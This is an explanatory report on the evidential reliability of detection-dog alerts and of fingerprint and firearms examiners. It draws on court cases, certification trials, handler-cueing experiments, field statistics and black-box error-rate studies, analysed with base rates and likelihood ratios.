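Seven alerts are too few to establish how often Payk's alerts lead to evidence. With three finds in seven alerts, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 10% to 82%. At the lower rate, three or more finds would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the higher rate, three or fewer would be equally rare. The seven also include the alert on Barritt's own car, whose outcome nobody knew before the search. Without it, the record is two finds in six alerts, or 33%, with an interval from about 4% to 78%.

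The perfect certification score is hard to interpret too, because the Idaho opinion doesn't say how many trials it took. If Payk had passed 20 blank vehicles without a false alert, that result would still be consistent with a false positive rate as high as 13.9%. If one car in ten contained drugs and Payk never missed any, about 44% of his alerts would be correct at that rate. That is close to his field record, even if residual odor caused none of the false alerts.

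But this cannot be the whole explanation, because such a dog would alert at fewer than one car in four, and Payk alerted at seven of nine. The certificate does not show whether officers chose cars that mostly smelled of drugs, as Craig's account suggests, or Payk alerted more readily on the road than in tests.

The justices could have upheld the search on a narrower ground. An alert need not be more likely right than wrong, so a 43% chance might itself count as a fair probability. They would then have had to consider what find rate would be too low. Their reasoning avoids that question, but if a handler can attribute every fruitless search to residual odor, almost no find rate could count against a certified dog.

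### When video opened the field records

Another Idaho defendant had more success by questioning whether the dog had smelled anything. The Idaho Supreme Court's *State v. Pendleton* (2023) concerned Edo, a Boise police dog who alerted almost immediately at Shawna Pendleton's car in October 2021. Officers found methamphetamine, marijuana and Xanax pills. Prosecutors provided a training summary and certification forms but refused to provide field records. The trial judge initially agreed with the prosecutors because Pendleton had given no reason to doubt Edo's training or his alert.

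Her lawyer had collected videos of Edo's earlier sniffs, which showed him going straight to door handles, sniffing briefly and looking to his handler for confirmation. The defense expert, Jerry Potter, wanted to know how often Edo alerted. He suspected that Edo had learned to alert at every vehicle or was responding to his handler, an effect researchers have tested in experiments. After watching the footage, the judge said it was "not that obvious" to him that the dog was working. He ordered prosecutors to produce a year of records, later reduced to four months. For each vehicle sniff, they had to supply any body-camera video, the handler's report, and police reports on any search that followed.

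The Idaho Supreme Court affirmed the order. It reasoned that *Florida v. Harris* had warned judges about field records but had not barred defendants from obtaining them. Federal courts differ on how easily a defendant can do so. In *United States v. Foreste*, the Second Circuit held that a trial judge was wrong to refuse such records on the ground that they "don't tell you anything". Courts in the Eighth Circuit want the defendant to cast doubt on the particular alert first.

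That requirement is hard to meet when the records are the most likely source of doubt. Pendleton met a similar one only because her lawyer had found videos independently. Disclosing the records may not be very burdensome, either. Federal public defenders wrote that federal prosecutors in Idaho routinely gave them about a year of deployment records.

In *Barritt*, the Idaho justices distinguished the two cases by the purpose of the records. Pendleton wanted the records in order to find out whether Edo was detecting odor at all, while Barritt used them only to show how seldom searches succeeded. The distinction makes sense, but either problem would appear in a log as a run of alerts after which officers found nothing. Barritt had no video to suggest which problem it was.

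Pendleton's success has not yet led to a ruling on Edo's reliability. She asked the judge to suppress the drugs because Edo was unreliable and because he had touched her car with his nose, which she called a trespass. The judge considered the trespass claim first and suppressed the evidence on that ground. The Idaho Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *State v. Pendleton* (2026) on October 14, almost five years after the sniff, and sent the case back. *Idaho Supreme Court rules the state must give drug dog records to defendant* (Dawson, 2023) reports that Edo retired in May 2023.

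### A dog that cannot say which drug it smelled

A dog that detects several drugs usually gives the same alert for all of them. This mattered little when all those drugs were illegal. In *United States v. Place* (1983) and *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a dog sniff of luggage or of a car's exterior isn't a search under the Fourth Amendment, because it reveals only contraband. Legal cannabis weakens that reasoning because the dog may be alerting to a legal drug.

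In *People v. McKnight* (2019), Colorado's highest court considered a sniff by a dog that would alert to marijuana as well as to drugs such as methamphetamine. Adults in Colorado may lawfully possess small amounts of marijuana. The court held that a sniff by such a dog is a search under the state's constitution because it can reveal lawful activity. Police therefore need probable cause before they use the dog, and they cannot use its alert to justify the sniff.

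Federal courts have been less willing to change the rule. In *United States v. Saine* (2025), a dog in Tennessee alerted at a truck, and officers found a pistol and a little of what looked like marijuana. The dog could not distinguish marijuana from hemp, a legal form of the same plant. In an opinion reprinted in the Milton and Charlotte Kramer Law Clinic's *Appendix* (2026), the Sixth Circuit upheld the search because probable cause doesn't require officers to rule out innocent explanations. The judges also relied on a police notice that linked Ricco Saine to drug trafficking, and on the motel's reputation for drug crime. They accepted that legal cannabis might one day become so common that an alert no longer indicated a fair probability of contraband, but the "sparse record" before them did not show that this had happened.

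In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Saine's lawyer, Pollis, argued that the presumption in *Florida v. Harris* depends on dogs detecting only contraband. He wrote that a dog can still detect cannabis perfectly, but that detecting cannabis is no longer the same as detecting a crime. He cited a survey in which 10.5% of Americans had used hemp-derived CBD in the past 30 days. That figure doesn't show how many cars smell of legal hemp, since a person can use CBD without carrying anything that smells of cannabis. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Saine's case on June 22 (*Order List*, 2026), without ruling on his argument.

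The effect of legal hemp depends on how common it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, 50 of them with illegal drugs, 32% of the dog's alerts were correct. If 50 of the other cars carry only legal hemp and the dog detects it equally well, the dog gives 180 alerts instead of 140, and only 25% of them lead to illegal drugs, although its certificate stays the same.

A lawyer can ask an officer who smells marijuana what he smelled, how strong it was and why he thought it illegal. A dog cannot answer those questions, but the Sixth Circuit saw no persuasive reason to treat the two differently. In *State v. Pendleton* (2025), a case about a dog named Edo that Idaho's highest court later reviewed, the Idaho Court of Appeals noted that a dog, unlike a person, cannot testify about its intentions.

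### Suspicion before the sniff

Canada limits when police may use a dog. Its Supreme Court has treated a sniff as a search since 2008, and police generally need reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, to conduct one. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), officers became suspicious of a man who had paid cash for a last-minute, one-way overnight flight from Vancouver to Halifax. A dog alerted to his bag, which contained cocaine, and the Court upheld the search. Justice Karakatsanis wrote that a method that catches an inordinate number of innocent people cannot be reasonable. Judges must therefore consider how reliable the particular dog is, though she set no minimum accuracy.

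Requiring suspicion before a sniff protects people who have given police no reason to single them out. It should also make a larger share of alerts correct, because suspicion raises the base rate of drugs among the cars sniffed. American officers may also choose suspicious-looking cars, as Wheetley did, but the Fourth Amendment doesn't require suspicion for a sniff during a lawful traffic stop.

### Scent lineups as proof of guilt

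Courts have demanded more when prosecutors use a dog's response to prove guilt. In *Winfrey v. State* (2010), Texas's highest criminal court considered a scent lineup, in which a dog smells an object from a crime and then scent samples from several people. Bloodhounds had matched Richard Winfrey's scent to a murdered man's clothing about three years after the killing. The court acquitted Winfrey, holding that a scent lineup cannot support a conviction when it is the only or main evidence.

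The handler in that case acknowledged that a match did not prove contact between the two men. At best, it connected Winfrey's scent with the clothing. This was the residual-odor problem again, in a case where a murder conviction depended on the match. After a drug dog alerts, officers can search the car for drugs, and prosecutors can use what they find at trial. Nobody could check the bloodhounds' match with a similar search.

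## How accurate detection dogs are, and how handlers influence them

Under *Florida v. Harris*, a judge will usually accept a certificate from a controlled test as enough to show that a dog's alert justified a search. But the organizations that issue certificates set their own tests, and researchers have only recently begun to check whether dogs that do well on a test also do well in more realistic searches. One such check, from October 2025, tested explosives dogs. Its scores don't apply directly to drug dogs, which look for other substances, but both kinds of dog learn from planted samples and depend on a handler to report what they find.

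### What a certification test involves

ANSI/ASB Standard 092 is a national standard for training and certifying explosives dogs in teams of one dog and its handler. The team searches rooms, parcels, luggage and the outsides of vehicles. It also takes an odor recognition test, in which the dog works along a line of containers whose smells are easy to reach. To pass, a team must alert to 90% of the hidden explosives, with a false alert rate below 10%.

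Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, ran this test with hides, blanks and distractors. Each hide contained one of six explosives, each blank was an empty container or box, and each distractor held something ordinary with a smell, such as motor oil, Play-Doh or taco seasoning. In one odor recognition test, the dog and handler had five minutes to search 24 boxes, six with explosives and six with distractors. Each day, one of the rooms contained no explosives.

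Blanks expose a dog that alerts at every box, and distractors expose one that alerts to anything that doesn't smell like an empty box.

The searches were single-blind, meaning that the two evaluators watching knew where the explosives were but the handler did not. When the dog alerted, the handler said so and named the spot, and the evaluators immediately said whether it was correct. The score therefore depends on the handler as well as the dog, because a dog may smell the explosive and hesitate without the handler noticing.

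For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) interviewed handlers at two of the three test sites. One said that a gun fires the same way for anyone, but a dog does not give its best for another handler. Aldo, the dog in *Florida v. Harris*, had earned his certificate with a different handler from the one who searched Harris's truck.

### No team reached the pass mark

The researchers tested 56 working teams from police, government and private companies, at an office building in the Southwest, a university in the Southeast and a prison in the West. Two teams left after the first morning, and none of the other 54 passed. The best team found 88% of the explosives, with a false alert rate of 6%, and seven more found at least 70%. Thirty-six teams found half or fewer.

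Karpinsky and her colleagues offer several explanations. Four of the six explosives are expensive or hard to obtain, which probably left many teams with little practice on them. The days were long and often hot, and some handlers may have been nervous. The standard may also be harder than the tests the teams were used to, some of which have smaller search areas or no odor recognition test. The pass mark itself is not unusual, since another certifying body, the North American Police Work Dog Association, requires 91.6% accuracy.

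Results also changed from one day to the next. At the Southeast site, the detection rate for one explosive rose from 25% on the first day to 74% on the second. At the Western site, the rate for another fell from 92% to 35%. A certificate usually records a dog's performance on one such occasion and then serves as evidence for a year or more.

Alerts from a team that fails the test can still have some value as evidence. A team that found 35% of the explosives with a 10% false alert rate would have a likelihood ratio of 3.5, compared with about 9 for a team that only just passed and almost 15 (0.88 / 0.06) for the best team.

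These ratios apply to single items, not whole searches. If false alerts are independent, a team with a 6% false-alert rate that checks ten harmless boxes will alert to at least one of them about 46% of the time. A judge who reads "6% false alerts" on a certificate needs to know whether it means 6% of boxes checked or 6% of cars searched.

The teams at the Southeast site found the most explosives but also had the most false alerts, 13% on the standard test compared with 6% in the Southwest. Karpinsky's group suspects that the Southeast handlers were more willing to call an alert. That willingness may be sensible when a miss could leave a bomb in a building, but it is harder to defend with drug dogs.

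### Realistic searches, staged by the same researchers

The same teams also worked through scenarios meant to resemble real deployments, including people carrying bags, piles of luggage and large outdoor areas. The eight teams that did best on the standard test averaged 79% on that test and 86% in the scenarios, where four of them found everything. Weak teams mostly did badly on both, although two that found between 36% and 50% on the standard test found 100% and 80% in the scenarios. Karpinsky and her colleagues conclude that the standard test may predict performance at work.

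Their evidence shows only that skill carries over from one controlled test to another, because the scenarios were also staged, on the same days and mostly with planted explosives. Real work has far fewer targets. One handler told Sucher and colleagues about searching "like 500 cars", none of which held a target, and said that was hard to recreate in training. A dog that stays alert for an afternoon of frequent finds may lose interest, or start guessing, after months without one.

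Sucher's team also surveyed explosives-dog handlers, recruiting them through social media and canine associations. Of those who answered, 92% said certification was compulsory, but only 14% had certified their dog to Standard 092, and 26% used no formal training guide.

### Taped parcels and marker pens

The parcel search gave the clearest sign of how narrow a dog's skill can be. In the Southwest, the researchers filled the boxes with packing material and office supplies and taped them shut. One of the 20 teams found the box containing a particular explosive on the first day, and eight of 12 did on the second. In the Southeast, where the boxes had no packing and the researchers only folded the flaps, seven of ten teams found it on the first day and all ten on the second. Many of the Southwest handlers said they didn't normally train with closed boxes.

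*Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to earlier trials, suggests that the dogs knew the smell but not how to search for it. Only five of the 13 certified teams found the explosive C4 in a taped parcel, but all 13 recognized it shortly afterward in a line of ventilated boxes. Trainers at the earlier trials had noticed dogs poking the top center of each box, which is where a folded box opens, but a taped box releases its odor mostly at the seams and corners.

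After less than half an hour of training per dog, the 13 teams found 16 of 26 hidden samples, up from seven. They also gave more false alerts. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from repeating the test.

Dogs can miss a target because there is too much of it. *Case Study* (Aviles-Rosa, McGuinness and Hall, 2021) investigated why two certified dogs sniffed an abandoned bag but did not alert to the 13 kilograms of explosive inside. Their agency normally trained with 30 grams. In a retest, all seven of the agency's teams found a bag with the 30-gram training sample, but only two alerted to the 13-kilogram bag. Both of those dogs also alerted to at least one bag stuffed with newspaper, so they may have been guessing. After the trainers taught the dogs to find 30 grams taken from the large bag, three of the seven found the full amount on the first attempt,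 which is no better than chance with three bags to choose from.

A perfect score with training samples of the usual size and packaging would not have predicted any of these failures.

In the Karpinsky trials, the items that most often caused false alerts were Sharpie marker pens and anti-static bags. Handlers label training samples with such pens and store explosives in such bags, so a dog could earn its reward for years by detecting ink or plastic instead of explosives. The programs that learned to recognize children instead of COVID-19 made the same kind of mistake. Testers can catch this mistake only by presenting the pen or the bag without the explosive.

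Some handlers gave nearly the opposite explanation. They thought their dogs were alerting to unfamiliar objects, because alerting to anything unusual in a test had tended to bring a reward. One dog alerted to the scent containers used in the trials, which she had never seen before. Each explanation could be true of some dogs, and the scores alone don't show which applies to a given alert.

### What handlers expect to find

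Dogs are very good at reading people, so a handler who expects drugs in a car may prompt an alert without knowing it. This is called handler cueing. Unintended cues also explain why a German horse named Clever Hans appeared to count early in the twentieth century. An investigation showed that he was responding to tiny changes in the posture and faces of his trainer and other onlookers.

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested the effect of handlers' expectations on 18 certified drug and explosives detection teams. The researchers used a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained drugs or explosives. According to UC Davis (2011), their university, they told handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red construction paper marked the scent in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained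 a target scent. To tempt the dogs, the researchers hid sausage and tennis balls in two rooms, in one of them at the spot marked with paper. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time.

In those 144 searches, handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong. In the rooms with paper, the alerts clustered at the marked spots, and handlers reported more alerts there than at the food and toys. The handlers' beliefs seem to have affected the location of alerts more than the dogs' interests did.

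But the paper did not clearly increase the number of alerts. The average number was about the same in all four rooms, though rooms without paper had more searches that ended with no alert. Later accounts often say that handlers who expected scent got more false alerts. The experiment could not test that properly, because the researchers had given every handler a reason to expect scent in every room.

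The study also left open whether the dogs or their handlers made the mistakes. An observer wrote down what the handlers reported, but nobody recorded what the dogs did. A dog may have sat down because its handler paused beside the paper, or it may have sniffed in passing and the handler called it an alert. Both errors are equally bad for the driver of a searched car, but the first calls for retraining the dog, while a supervisor could catch the second by watching video. Lit, a former dog handler, wanted other researchers to repeat the study with cameras. She also cautioned that the results did not mean the teams could not do their work.

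DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, used cameras and found less handler influence. They asked 20 professional and 39 amateur teams to search three areas. The first two areas each contained one hide, and the third was blank. Half the handlers knew there were exactly two hides, and the rest didn't know the number. In the blank area, 40% of professional teams and 51% of amateur teams gave a false alert, and knowing the number made no significant difference. Among the amateurs, two of the eight informed handlers who had already found both hides still called an alert in the third area.

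The result is weak evidence against cueing. With ten professional teams in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Many teams had missed a hide earlier, so an informed handler might reasonably have expected to find it in the blank area. Informed and uninformed handlers also reported similar expectations afterward, which suggests the instructions had not changed their beliefs much. Lit's handlers, by contrast, thought they knew exactly where a scent was hidden. An officer who has just watched a nervous driver contradict himself may have expectations closer to theirs.

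The videos did show that handlers' knowledge affected how the teams searched. Amateur handlers who did not know the number of hides spent 69 seconds longer in the blank area than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. When professional teams missed a hide, the dog had usually sniffed at it longer than at a comparable spot nearby, by an average of about 9.5 seconds. The dog had apparently noticed something but not given an alert the handler could recognize.

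Evaluators can cue a team too, and Karpinsky and her colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have done so. In a second experiment, DeChant and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the judge watched the search or faced a wall. The judge was a researcher who knew about unintentional cueing and took care to avoid it, so the result doesn't rule out cueing by a police trainer who wants a colleague's dog to pass. The searches with the judge facing the wall were also not strictly double-blind, because she still knew where the hide was and told the handler whether each alert was right.

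### What police find after an alert

The largest field records come from New South Wales, Australia, where police use dogs to screen crowds at music festivals. The NSW Police Force's *Statistics for searches, detections and admissions following drug dog indications* cover eight years to mid-2019. Police searched people 100,047 times after a dog indicated them, and found drugs in 32,664 searches (33%). In another 54,961 (55%), they found no drugs, but the person admitted recently using or possessing them. That leaves about 12% with neither drugs nor an admission.

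By the police count, the dogs were wrong about one person in eight. If only finds of drugs count as correct, they were wrong about two in three. The admissions are consistent with dogs smelling what is left on clothes after the drug has gone, but they are weak evidence that the dog was right, because people made them to police officers during a search. The figures also lack a comparison with people the dogs ignored. At a festival where many people have recently used drugs, some of them would have made the same admission.

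Newer figures look worse. AAP's *False drug dog signs driving obscenely high searches*, a news agency report, gives a success rate of 25% for more than 94,000 searches between 2013 and June 2023. That works out to about 23,500 finds over the decade, but the earlier release lists 24,280 for the six years to mid-2019 alone, so police must have counted differently for the two sets of figures. A lawyer who quotes either rate in court should expect to explain what counts as a search and what counts as a find.

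The rate also depends on whom police choose to search. Between 2014–15 and 2015–16, the number of searches fell from 14,254 to 10,215 while the number of finds barely changed, so the success rate rose from 29.5% to 42%. The dogs may have improved, but it is at least as likely that police sent them to different places or stopped searching people on weaker grounds. AAP notes that a dog's indication does not by itself entitle police to search and that officers must first ask questions, so the figures reflect the officer's judgment as well as the dog's accuracy.

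This is clearer in strip searches, because officers are supposed to reserve them for stronger suspicion. Redfern Legal Centre (2025), a community legal service in Sydney, reports that police found drugs in 40.4% of 6,716 strip searches that followed a dog's indication over ten years. According to an official answer in NSW Parliament's *Police Drug Enforcement* (2026), police found drugs in 217 of 355 such searches in 2024 (about 61%) and 132 of 213 in 2025 (about 62%).

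American field records are smaller. Hinkel and Mahr's *Tribune analysis* (2011) examined three years of traffic-stop data from Chicago's suburbs for the *Chicago Tribune*. Police found drugs or paraphernalia after 44% of alerts, but after 27% of alerts on cars with Hispanic drivers. Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants* reports that the dogs' defenders blamed some of the fruitless searches on traces of drugs that had once been in the cars, but conceded that this did not explain everything.

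Handlers who expected Hispanic drivers to carry drugs could have produced this gap by cueing their dogs, but officers could also have produced it by calling for a dog on weaker grounds when the driver was Hispanic. If a dog's alerts had a likelihood ratio of 9 for every driver, they would lead to drugs 44% of the time when 8% of the cars it sniffed contained them, and 27% of the time when 4% did. A dog with no bias in its alerts could therefore have both success rates. The Tribune's figures are good evidence that searches of Hispanic drivers failed more often, but they can't show whether the bias entered before the dog arrived.

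### A dog that alerted 93% of the time

Illinois police stopped Larry Bentley in October 2010 for drifting out of his lane. A drug dog named Lex alerted at the car, and officers found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine in a hidden compartment. Bentley's lawyers obtained Lex's field record. Chief Judge Wood (2015) reports in *United States of America v. Larry Bentley* that Lex alerted on 93% of the vehicles he was called to sniff, and that officers found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts.

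Those two percentages are enough to calculate a limit on how much Lex's alert was worth as evidence. The calculation assumes that they cover the same sniffs, which the opinion doesn't expressly say. Of every 100 cars, Lex alerts on 93, and a search finds drugs in 59.5% of those, or 55.3 cars. At least 55% of the cars he sniffed therefore contained drugs that a search would find. Nobody knows what was in the seven cars without an alert. The assumption most favorable to Lex is that none of them contained drugs, which would mean he never missed any.

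| Per 100 cars | Lex alerts | Lex does not alert | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search would find drugs | 55.3 | 0 | 55.3 |
| A search would find none | 37.7 | 7 | 44.7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

In this best case his sensitivity is 100% and his false positive rate is 37.7 / 44.7, or 84%. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.84, about 1.2, so an alert raised the chance that a search would succeed from 55.3% to 59.5%. If about four of the seven remaining cars had drugs, the ratio falls to 1, which means an alert did not change the chance that a search would succeed.

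Lex's success rate was mostly due to the officers' choice of cars. They called him only when they were already suspicious, and on these figures their suspicion was right more than half the time without him. This matters even if the police were usually right, partly because a judge can question an officer about his reasons for suspecting someone, and an alert makes those reasons less important. In Bentley's case the government conceded that it had no probable cause without the alert. Wood thought it may have conceded too quickly, because Bentley had kept changing his story, a spare tire lay on the back seat, and he was carrying far more cash than he had admitted.

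The head of the institute that trained Lex said he didn't like to see such a high alert rate, but attributed it to police calling the dog only to suspicious cars. That accounts for part of it. But if 55% of the cars contained drugs, a dog that found all of them and wrongly alerted on one clean car in ten would alert on about 60%, not 93%. The other alerts must have come from lingering odor, drugs that officers overlooked, or Lex alerting regardless of what he smelled.

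Lex had a motive for alerting too often, because his handler, Justin Shively, gave him a rubber hose stuffed with a sock for every alert in the field, whether or not there were drugs in the car. Wood called this "a terrible way to promote accurate detection". Handlers don't know whether a field alert is right until officers have searched the car, and a late reward teaches a dog little. They could instead reward dogs only in exercises, where they can find out at once whether an alert is right.

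Wood nevertheless upheld the search, relying on Lex's training records as well as his field record. She considered 59.5% good enough even without *Florida v. Harris*, and noted that other federal appeals courts had accepted dogs with rates of 57% and 43%. She also warned against "a race to the bottom". But these rates don't show which dog is more reliable. The dog with a likelihood ratio of 9 in the Chicago example had a success rate of 44%, lower than Lex's, yet its alerts were much stronger evidence. A court that compares only success rates could prefer the dog whose officers were better at picking which cars it sniffed.

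### Separating the dog from the officer

Working out the limit on Lex's alerts required a record of the sniffs where he did not alert as well as those where he did. Without both, a dog that alerts at nearly everything can go unnoticed. The New South Wales figures omit the people whom dogs passed without alerting. Logging every sniff takes little extra work. The log can also reveal that a dog's behavior has changed since its last certificate, provided police have not changed which cars they bring it to.

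A controlled test can help explain why a dog's log looks bad, because the officers' choice of cars doesn't affect the result. In April 2012, eighteen months after the Bentley stop, Lex failed two simulated vehicle searches, and police took him off duty for two weeks. Those failures are evidence about Lex that his success rate on the road could not provide, though they don't prove that he was unreliable in 2010.

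A dog that depends on its handler's cues may do perfectly in weekly exercises where the handler has hidden the drugs himself, and badly when he doesn't know where they are. A department therefore needs scores from both kinds of test to detect cueing. A large gap between them points to cueing, though the evaluator in the blind test shouldn't know the answers either.

A good score on a blind test doesn't account for the handler's suspicion at the roadside, which may lead him to cue the dog. The test gives him no reason to suspect one car more than another, but during a traffic stop he may have heard that the driver is nervous and carrying too much cash. A department could reduce that influence by having the handler run the dog before the other officers explain why they called him.

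## Error-rate studies of human examiners

Fingerprint and firearms examiners are also opaque detectors, even though they can answer questions in court. Testing them is the best way to learn how often they are right.

### Reasons that nobody can repeat

A latent print is a fingerprint that someone leaves unintentionally, and it is often small or smudged. An examiner compares it with an exemplar, a cleaner print from a known person, and decides whether both came from the same finger. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) notes that examiners have no quantitative standard for how much similarity is enough and rely on expertise instead.

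An examiner can show a jury the features that match, such as points where a ridge ends or splits, but the examiner's conclusion may have influenced which features were marked. PCAST, the panel of presidential science advisers, describes experiments by FBI scientists in which examiners marked features on a latent print and then saw the known print. In more than 90% of identifications, they then revised the features they had marked, adding features more often than removing them. The number of marked features also jumped at about seven for most examiners, but at 12 for those who worked under a rule requiring 12 points. Some examiners had probably reached a conclusion first and then looked for enough features to support it.

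Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, attribute much of the disagreement between examiners to unstated personal thresholds.

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. Under the theory of their professional body, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), they may declare an identification when the marks are in "sufficient agreement", meaning agreement so close that the examiner considers a different source a practical impossibility. PCAST called this definition circular. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, Chief Justice Fader (2023) recounts the cross-examination of Scott McVeigh, a police firearms examiner who could not give the smallest number of matching marks he had ever relied on, or say whether it was as low as two.

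### What PCAST required

PCAST's 2016 report distinguishes two kinds of validity that courts often treat as one. For a method to have foundational validity, studies must show that examiners repeat their own results, that different examiners agree, and that the results are accurate enough for the intended use. For the method to be valid as applied, the examiner in the case must have shown in tests that they can use it, and the evidence must resemble the samples in the studies.

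Scientists can validate an objective method, such as analyzing DNA from one person, by checking each step. PCAST held that this is impossible when the steps take place in an examiner's head, and that only a black-box study, in which many examiners judge samples whose origin the researchers know, can validate such a method. Experience, certification and records of past cases cannot replace such a study. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake, but that rate is correct only if every mistake was discovered.

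Justice Kagan raised a similar objection to dogs' field records, but it is stronger for fingerprint examiners. Officers who search a car after an alert usually learn whether it contained drugs, while a false fingerprint match can send someone to prison without anyone discovering the mistake.

PCAST also set conditions for a good study:

- it includes many examiners, and enough samples of the quality found in real cases;
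- neither the examiners nor the people they deal with know the answers;
- the researchers fix the design and analysis in advance;
- the people who run or oversee it have no stake in the result;
- other scientists can review the data; and
- separate groups reach similar results.

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid based on two studies. It rejected bitemark comparison and found that firearms comparison needed one more good study. It was lenient about independence, since FBI scientists had helped run the better of the two fingerprint studies and the FBI has a stake in fingerprint evidence. PCAST recommended that outsiders take part in future studies.

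### The FBI's fingerprint test, step by step

The FBI study grew out of a mistake. After the FBI attributed a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombing to the wrong man, a review committee recommended testing examiners. Ulery and colleagues, from the FBI Laboratory and the nonprofit Noblis, did so in five steps:

1. They gathered 356 latent prints from 21 people, along with 484 exemplars, and knew which finger had left each one.
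2. They made 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the latter difficult, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints.
3. They recruited 169 working examiners and randomly assigned each about 100 pairs.
4. Software first showed the latent print alone, and the examiner decided whether it was good enough to compare. If it was, the exemplar appeared, and the examiner chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive. Nobody could return to an earlier pair.
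5. The researchers checked the answers against the ground truth.

In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the examiners made six false identifications, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching pairs, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once. PCAST, which counted only conclusive answers, put the false positive rate at 1 in 604, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 1 in 306. The other fingerprint study it accepted, by a different crime laboratory, had a rate of 1 in 24, with an upper limit of 1 in 18.

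No two examiners in the FBI study made the same false identification, and in five of the six cases a large majority correctly excluded the pair. A second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would therefore probably have caught the mistake. Examiners also sometimes change their own answers. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that 72 examiners, retested after about seven months, repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became inconclusive.

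### Prints from a larger database

As a database grows, a search is more likely to turn up a stranger's finger that looks nearly right. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, tested whether this leads to more false identifications. They gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each, 20 from the same finger and 80 from different fingers, using exemplars from searches of the FBI's newer and larger database. The 14,224 responses divided as follows:

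| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The false positive rate was close to the earlier one. An identification was about 300 times as probable when the prints matched as when they did not (62.6% / 0.2%). The same ratio was 9 for an alert from the hypothetical dog that was right about nine cars in ten. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the ratio would be higher without that person and lower if a few more participants had made similar errors. No second examiner repeated any of the false identifications, but examiners repeated 15% of the false exclusions.

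A database search can also fail to return the right print to the examiner. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center at Iowa State University, describes a test in which examiners made no false identifications, and only two false exclusions when the search had returned the correct candidate. They reported no match for 41% of the test prints, although the source was in the database. Most of these misses must have come from the search, and a study of examiners alone would not measure them.

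### Volunteers and unfinished tests

Most of the examiners in the 2011 study were volunteers, and all of them knew they were being tested. Weak examiners may be less willing to volunteer, and people often take more care when they know someone is watching. PCAST warned that error rates in casework might be higher for this reason. They could also be lower, because the study's participants were anonymous and had no colleague to check their answers.

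Slipping test prints into ordinary casework would help settle this. Ulery and colleagues thought it might be feasible in laboratories where all the work is electronic, but perhaps not where examiners handle physical evidence and must document who has held it.

Another problem is that some participants in the 2025 study didn't finish, as To and Cuellar (2026) point out in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. About 9% of the 15,600 responses expected from the 156 examiners are missing. If the missing answers would have resembled the rest, the error rates are unaffected. But if examiners would have made false identifications in 2% of the missing comparisons of prints from different fingers, the overall false positive rate would be nearly 0.4% instead of 0.2%.

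### What counts as an error

Early firearms studies reported almost no errors, largely because they used closed-set tests, in which the gun that fired each bullet is always among the choices. An examiner can get every answer right by picking the closest match. In real cases, the gun that fired the bullet may not be among those examined. PCAST combined four closed-set studies and found one false positive per 5,103 conclusive answers.

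The rate was 1 in 66 in the first firearms study PCAST considered well designed, by the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Iowa. Each of 218 examiners received 15 problems, and each problem asked whether a cartridge case came from the same pistol as three others. In the 2,178 comparisons where it came from a different pistol, examiners correctly eliminated the pistol 1,421 times, made 22 false identifications, and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The error rate depends on what one does with those 735 answers:

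| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

The Ames researchers did not count inconclusive answers as errors, because sometimes the marks are too poor to support a conclusion. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to eliminate a gun except on very strong grounds. PCAST left inconclusive answers out of the total when calculating error rates, since prosecutors mostly use conclusive results against defendants. It imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false identifications in 1,000 tests. Calling that a 1% error rate would be misleading, because every conclusion was wrong. David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defense in the *Abruquah* case, wanted to count inconclusive answers as errors. He reasoned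 that each pair had a correct answer and that examiners could protect their scores by declining to give one.

Juries would learn more from how often examiners answer "inconclusive" under each hypothesis than from any of the three percentages. For cartridge cases fired from the same pistol, the rates Fader reports imply 1,075 identifications, 11 inconclusive answers and 4 false eliminations. An identification was about 98 times more probable if the cases came from the same pistol, and an inconclusive answer was about 33 times more probable if they came from different pistols. In this study, "inconclusive" was good evidence for the defense, although most jurors would presumably take it as neutral.

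These ratios still assume that examiners behave in casework as they do in tests, where there is no penalty for an inconclusive answer. If they had turned one in ten of the 735 inconclusive answers into identifications, the false positive rate would have been 4.4% and the ratio for an identification would have been about 22 instead of 98.

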